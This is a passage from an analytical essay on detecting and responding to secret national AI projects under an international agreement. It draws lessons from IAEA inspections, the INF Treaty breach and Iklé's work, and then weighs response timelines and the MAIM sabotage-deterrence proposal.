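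The IAEA noticed the first inconsistencies in July 1992, about two months after inspections began. In February 1993 it demanded a special inspection of the two sites. North Korea refused, saying they were military. In March it announced that it would leave the NPT, but it suspended that decision in June. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, describes how operators hastily unloaded the reactor's fuel in May 1994 in a way that made it virtually impossible to reconstruct what the reactor had produced. Under a later deal, inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor a freeze on its facilities until North Korea expelled them in December 2002. In its *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), the IAEA concedes that it "never had the complete picture".

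Inspectors under an AI agreement could end up in the same position. If a company's power bills showed that its chips had been busy for three months longer than it had declared, the inspectors would have good evidence of a false declaration, but they would not know what the company had trained or where it had sent copies of the model.

### What the record leaves out

Inspectors look even less effective when other countries are included. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, counts four prominent recent cases of illicit nuclear activity and finds that the IAEA itself detected only North Korea's. In all four, the IAEA appeared to be meeting its formal goals for timely detection while the violations went on.

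Historians can study only the secret weapons programmes that were discovered or admitted. Iraq's programme was exposed after it lost a war, and the Soviet programme came to light as the country was falling apart. South Africa built six nuclear weapons while outside the NPT, dismantled them, and told the world only in 1993. A government that avoided such upheavals and stayed silent might have kept its programme hidden, so the known cases probably make such programmes look harder to hide than they are.

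Successful deterrence is also missing from the record, because a leader who asks about a secret weapon, hears that inspectors would probably find it and drops the idea may leave no written trace. Iraq's rejection of gaseous diffusion is known only because inspectors later questioned the people who made the decision. If many governments gave up at that stage, the known cases would make monitoring look less useful than it was.

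States that complied may also have had other reasons for not building nuclear weapons. Some never wanted them, some could not afford them, and some, such as Japan and West Germany, had an American promise of protection. They would have signed the NPT readily because they gave up little by doing so. The table shows how this could mislead a researcher. It uses 100 hypothetical states, 20 of which are tempted by nuclear weapons, and assumes that half of the tempted states start a secret programme whether or not they have joined the treaty.

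| | Treaty members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| States with no interest | 76 | 4 |
| Tempted states | 8 | 12 |
| Secret programmes | 4 | 6 |
| Share of states with a programme | 5% | 38% |

Members appear almost eight times less likely to cheat, even though the treaty has no effect at all.

### Studies of treaties and compliance

*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses 13 quantitative studies of whether NPT membership is associated with fewer nuclear weapons programmes. The studies' findings differ. The article concludes that the treaty's effect may be impossible to isolate because membership is so closely tied to states' reasons for joining. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, the political scientists who compiled the list of studies, are more hopeful. In their own study, they tried to correct for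 states' differing willingness to join treaties and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

Even if that finding is right, it does not show how much of the effect came from inspections. Fuhrmann and Lupu suggest that the treaty works partly by giving states information about one another, which deters cheating, and partly through domestic politics. Membership is also a crude measure of the risk of discovery. Iraq was a member throughout the 1980s, and its leaders had good reason to think that risk was low. According to a Belfer Center paper, many states would have kept a weapons option "just in case" without effective verification. That is plausible, but no study can observe how the Cold War would have gone without inspectors.

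No country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its inspections, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. North Korea tested its first bomb only after it had announced its withdrawal and expelled the inspectors. This is better evidence that inspections obstruct the last steps to a bomb than that they deter countries from starting, since Iraq and North Korea both started weapons programmes anyway.

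Kaplow (2013) argues that members of an agreement judge how well it is likely to work from its track record, and that this affects whether they comply. On this view, the discovery of Iraq's programme could have encouraged other violators by showing how much inspectors had missed, while the quick exposure of North Korea's false declaration could have discouraged them. A new AI agreement would have no track record, so its first few cases might influence governments more than its published detection rates.

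Civilian nuclear power offers a more direct test of whether visibility discourages secret work. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, finds that countries with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, even though such programmes make building them technically easier. He argues that a civilian programme draws foreign attention, which makes a parallel weapons programme more likely to be noticed, and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. A large AI industry would also give a country more to lose. It is less clear that it would make a secret project easier to notice, because monitors would have to find the project among many more chips, engineers and data centres.

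## From detection to a response in time

Inspectors exposed North Korea's false declaration within months, but the country kept its plutonium and went on to test a bomb. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, had described this problem in a January 1961 Foreign Affairs article, "After Detection—What?" He argued that governments were putting great effort into detecting violations and too little into deciding how to respond. A government planning to cheat considers the response it expects as well as its chance of being caught. If it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction", even excellent monitoring will not deter it.

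Iklé's earlier RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), divided the possible consequences into four groups. World opinion might turn against the violator, or the injured country might respond politically. The injured country might also take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, or it might go further and leave the violator worse off.

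*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Brad Roberts, 2001) reports that Iklé expected world opinion to deter little because the public soon forgets. He thought sanctions would worry a cautious government more than an adventurous one, and that the injured country might drop them to protect policies it cared about more. He also thought that measures that only restored the balance would not deter much. If one country secretly tested nuclear weapons and the other responded by resuming its own tests, the country that cheated would have gained a head start or, at worst, lost nothing.

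After such a response, a violator loses only whatever the agreement was worth to it. Setting that loss to zero in the deterrence formula slightly overstates the problem, because it implies that cheating is worthwhile unless discovery is certain. If an undetected violation would leave the violator 10 units better off, and discovery would make it lose an agreement worth 2 units, a chance of discovery above about 83 per cent is enough to deter it.

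Iklé therefore wanted governments to threaten a larger military build-up than they would have carried out without the treaty. He admitted that this required a "double sacrifice", since they would have to pay for the weapons and accept the danger of a faster arms race. The threat may be harder to believe for AI, because a government that signed an agreement for fear of losing control of advanced AI would be threatening to build more of it.

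### Noticing, attributing, persuading and acting

Governments have to take four steps between a violation and a penalty. First, somebody notices a sign of the violation, such as a missing shipment of chips. Second, analysts attribute it by working out what the activity is, who is responsible and whether it breaks a rule. Third, they persuade their own leaders and usually other governments. Fourth, those governments act in a way that stops the project or makes its owner regret it.

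Each step can fail for a different reason. A satellite might photograph a data centre the week it opens without showing whether the government or a private company controls it. Analysts might be sure that a government is responsible but unable to convince anyone else. Even governments that accept the evidence may do nothing, because they trade heavily with the violator or need its help elsewhere.

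Persuasion becomes harder as more countries join an agreement, because a violation may threaten only some of them. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members took little interest in Iraq's. Other governments had also learned to doubt American evidence. The Reagan administration failed to convince many allies that "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia was a Soviet-backed chemical or biological attack, and the Clinton administration failed to persuade critics that a pharmaceutical plant it had bombed in Sudan was making weapons. But Roberts adds that some governments presumably find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to join in a punishment.

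Governments can complete all four steps quickly. An American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962. President Kennedy announced the discovery on 22 October, American diplomats showed photographs at the United Nations three days later, and the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw the missiles on 28 October. The photographs were clear, the missiles were close to the United States, and Kennedy could blockade the island by sea. The crisis also brought the two countries close to nuclear war.

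### Russia and the INF Treaty

Russia's breach of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty took much longer to resolve. The treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections had ended in 2001, so the United States was relying on satellites and other intelligence when Russia began testing a new cruise missile, the 9M729.

| Date | Event | Time since first test |
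|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Russia begins flight tests | – |
| End of 2011 | American officials see a possible violation | About 3 years |
| May 2013 | The United States raises it with Russia | About 5 years |
| January 2014 | The United States informs its NATO allies | Almost 6 years |
| July 2014 | The United States publicly accuses Russia | About 6 years |
| December 2018 | NATO foreign ministers jointly declare a violation | About 10 years |
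| August 2019 | The United States leaves the treaty | About 11 years |

Attribution was slow partly because of how Russia tested the missile. The treaty let each side test sea-based and air-launched missiles from a fixed launcher on land. Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained in November 2018 that Russia had flown the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flown the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test could look legal by itself, so analysts had to show that both involved the same missile.

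The United States privately gave Russia a good deal of evidence, including the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of tests, but told the public very little. An American official first named the missile publicly in late 2017, after Russia had deployed it. Until then, outside experts could not easily check the charge, and Russia could claim not to know which missile the Americans meant.

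Publishing more might have shown Russia how American intelligence had linked the two sets of tests, and helped it hide the next programme. The United States partly avoided this problem by briefing allies in secret. In July 2018, NATO leaders said only that, unless Russia gave a credible answer, a violation was the "most plausible assessment". That November, the Dutch government told parliament that its own intelligence confirmed the violation, which gave other countries a reason to believe the charge without seeing the American sources.

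AI monitors could do the same if several countries had the skill to examine the evidence independently. They could also use a secret source to choose a site, then collect evidence there that they could publish, such as commercial satellite images or an inspector's measurements. For example, if an engineer's tip led them to an unlisted substation, they could show other governments the substation without mentioning the engineer. A violator might still ask why they had looked there.

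The US response did not restore the protection the treaty had provided. The United States restricted exports to two Russian companies in 2017, with no visible effect on the missile, and its withdrawal from the treaty left Russia free to deploy more. In October 2025, Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had used the 9M729 against his country. Withdrawal allowed the United States to build similar missiles, which it also wanted in order to counter China, which had never joined the treaty. This was close to the restorative response that Iklé had expected to deter little.

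### How long would governments have?

Under an AI agreement, governments would have to respond to a secret project before it could use its advantage to stop them. An ordinary data centre takes about two years to plan and build, and a large training run takes perhaps three months. Nobody knows how long a finished model would take to give its owner a decisive advantage, so the following example assumes nine months.

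A state starts building a hidden data centre in month 0, turns it on in month 24, finishes training in month 27 and has a decisive advantage in month 36. Other governments need 12 months from the first sign of the project to stop it: two to attribute it, four to persuade one another and six for their response to take effect.

| First sign | Month | Response takes effect | Compared with end of training | Compared with decisive advantage |
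|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip orders and construction | 6 | Month 18 | 9 months before | 18 months before |
| Heat and power use | 24 | Month 36 | 9 months after | Same month |
| Use of the finished model | 30 | Month 42 | 15 months after | 6 months after |

Only the first of these signs leaves enough time to stop the model from being created. If monitors have a 40 per cent chance of spotting the construction and a 90 per cent chance of eventually spotting the model in use, deterrence depends on the 40 per cent chance. A state facing that risk would go ahead if it stood to gain as much as it could lose.

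Early discovery also makes a response easier. A supplier can withhold chips more easily than anyone can recover them after delivery. The violator has also spent less money and staked less of its reputation at that stage, so it can abandon the site and claim it was a warehouse. After training, its leaders would have to delete a model that might be their country's most valuable asset, and nobody could verify that they had deleted every copy.

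But early evidence is also the most ambiguous, because a state that is still building a data centre has not yet used it to break a limit on training. Governments could therefore match their first response to the strength of the evidence. An unexplained construction site might justify a request for a visit and a pause in chip deliveries. If the state had an innocent explanation, it would lose a few weeks.

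An agreement could also set deadlines in advance, so that governments would not have to negotiate each step during a crisis. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave the parties up to 24 days to settle a dispute over inspectors' access to a suspicious site. It also let a single party start a 30-day process that restored United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, so no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany started this process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them, so the deadline sped up the legal decision but did not ensure that every country would enforce it.

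Faster AI development could remove most of the margin in the example. xAI says it built its Colossus data centre, with 100,000 H100s, in 122 days by putting it in an existing factory. If a state converted a factory in four months, trained its model in one and had a decisive advantage three months later, the project would take eight months. Monitors who noticed it after one month would have four months to stop the state from finishing the model and seven to stop it from gaining the advantage. A response that took 12 months would come five months after the state had gained the advantage.

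The last stage is the hardest to predict. Many AI developers hope that AI systems will do AI research without human help, with each generation building a better one. Hendrycks and Khoja write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that most projections put the time from fully automated research to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) at months to years. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), thinks it could take only days to weeks. Governments might succeed in repeating the INF process, with some urgency, at the slow end of this range, but at the fast end they would have to decide before the research began.

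### What the response could be

Cutting off a violator's supply of new chips is the most direct peaceful response. Sales of AI computing power are growing so fast that, in an open race, a country without new chips would soon fall behind. But under an agreement that limits everyone else, the chips it already has might be enough. The threat is also weak against a state that makes its own chips, and becomes weaker as its factories improve.

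Scher and colleagues include economic sanctions and visa bans in their draft agreement. These can hurt a government without affecting its AI project, but they usually take months or years to do so. They can still matter to a state that expects to face the consequences. Robert Gallucci, who led the American negotiations with North Korea in the 1990s, credited sanctions with helping to bring its leaders to a deal (Roberts). But a government that expects AI to make it invulnerable within a year has less reason to worry about its exports.

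Any formal penalty would also depend on who decided it. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China govern the agreement together at first, because it could not work without them. They are also the countries best able to run a large secret project. If one accused the other, the accused country would be one of the judges, and the accuser would probably have to act without its support.

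The other governments could instead leave the agreement and resume frontier development. This threat might deter a state from cheating to get ahead, since it would lose its head start if the others had kept their chips and research teams ready. But if they had closed data centres and let their researchers go, they would need time to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A secret project discovered after that long could already be ahead.

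The remaining option is to disable the project by force, for example through computer sabotage or bombing. The Stuxnet program, probably an American and Israeli operation, damaged about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and carried on. Bombing can also make later monitoring harder. After Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and for months inspectors could not verify what had happened to its highly enriched uranium. A violator whose data centre has been bombed could similarly expel inspectors and move its remaining chips.

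### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for deterrence by sabotage requires no agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, because the rival could then dominate or destroy everyone else, and that the danger would be just as great if the rival lost control of the system. Other states would therefore sabotage the rival's project, and the expectation of sabotage would discourage the rival from trying.

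The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under MAIM, however, a state threatens to attack before its rival finishes developing the AI, rather than to retaliate after being attacked. Hendrycks and colleagues describe escalating measures that start with spying. A state could then secretly corrupt a training run, openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power systems, and bomb the data centre only if all this failed.

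MAIM therefore relies on seeing a rival's project. Hendrycks and colleagues think states can detect these projects because AI companies guard their secrets poorly and the data centres are huge. They estimate that building a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long, or six to ten years instead of two. Rivals would have more time to find it and act. But that estimate concerns a site that could survive bombing. A state that only wanted to avoid notice could use an ordinary factory, which would be much quicker.

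A secret project is the hardest case for MAIM, because rivals cannot sabotage a site they have not found. If they have a 50 per cent chance of finding it in time, and a 60 per cent chance of then disabling it, they will stop the project 30 per cent of the time. If success is worth 10 to the state running the project and failure loses it only the 1 it invested, the project's expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 1 = 6.7.

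In March 2025, Iskander Rehman and two RAND colleagues raised the underlying objection that a state which gives up its project in response to a threat loses much the same thing as a state whose project is sabotaged. A violator might therefore as well try, which was also Iklé's complaint about restorative measures.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that isn't deterred. The state has to spend money and time protecting its project, and other states can judge how determined it is from its reaction to minor sabotage. They also doubt that any state would continue once it understood how far its rivals would go. That last argument depends on threats that go beyond sabotaging the project, and those are the threats most likely to start a war.

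### Acting on ambiguous evidence

Governments relying on MAIM would have to judge how close a rival was to superintelligence from ambiguous evidence. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centres are the easiest things to count, but that new algorithms may matter as much. China's DeepSeek surprised American policymakers in January 2025 with R1, which it had developed for much less than leading American companies were spending. Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts and to involve many laboratories, which would make it hard for spies to follow.

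Both false alarms and missed detections could be disastrous. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and attacks what turns out to be a national cloud-computing programme. In another, American spies miss a powerful new type of model until China has superintelligence.

Fear of missing a dangerous project makes a state more likely to attack a harmless one. A state might expect to lose 100 if its rival gained a decisive advantage and 10 from the conflict that an attack would start. If an attack were certain to work, the state would have reason to launch one whenever it put the chance of its rival gaining that advantage above 10 per cent. Nine out of ten attacks launched at that threshold would hit a project that would not have produced such an advantage. The state would do better to wait if another month of monitoring could settle the matter and its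 rival needed a year. If it thought its rival might need only weeks, it could not safely wait.

Each government would also know that the other was making this calculation. A government that expected an attack might strike first, even if it had no plan to build superintelligence, and its preparations would seem to confirm the other side's fears. Rehman and his colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Spying could add to the tension because, as Arnold notes, an agent who watches a rival's laboratory can also steal its methods.

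Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that states would have the same fears and weapons even if nobody had proposed MAIM. In their view, MAIM makes those fears easier to manage because it calls for governments to discuss what would provoke them, start with limited measures and let each other verify how their data centres are being used.

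This reply fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does less to show that governments could monitor AI development well enough to avoid that danger. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter fully automated AI research, which could begin inside a known data centre without changing its power use or appearance. Their best answer is the verification they hope MAIM will encourage, much of which does not exist yet.

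They also argue that deterrence can work without an exact threshold for retaliation. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested how destructive it would have to be. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* gives the similar example of Russian pilots near NATO territory, who cannot know exactly what would get them shot down. A power cut caused by a cyberattack or an aircraft near a border is easy to notice, but a state could expand its AI research a little each month, and its rivals might never find a moment that seemed to justify an attack.

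Delaney estimates about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60 per cent chance that it would carry out sabotage serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 per cent. These figures are one analyst's guesses, but they show how a threat can probably fail even when each step is plausible.

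Rehman's two co-authors, Michael Mazarr and Karl Mueller, would rather make an attack pointless. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects AI to improve gradually and unevenly, so that no single breakthrough lets one country disarm another. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each invests in its own AI, its intelligence services and its ability to withstand harm from AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare for rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons.

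Some of these precautions would make a clandestine project harder to find. Mazarr's list includes hiding AI facilities and spreading them out, which is also what a violator would do. If every country moved its chips into small, disguised sites for protection, monitors could no longer treat a disguised site as suspicious. Delaney points out that supporters of MAIM might instead want data centres in remote places, with computer security weak enough for rivals to see what was happening inside. Weak security would also help thieves and terrorists. Governments could avoid part of the conflict between protection and monitoring by giving declared data centres spare equipment, backup power and air defences, none of which would stop a satellite from finding them or an inspector from visiting.
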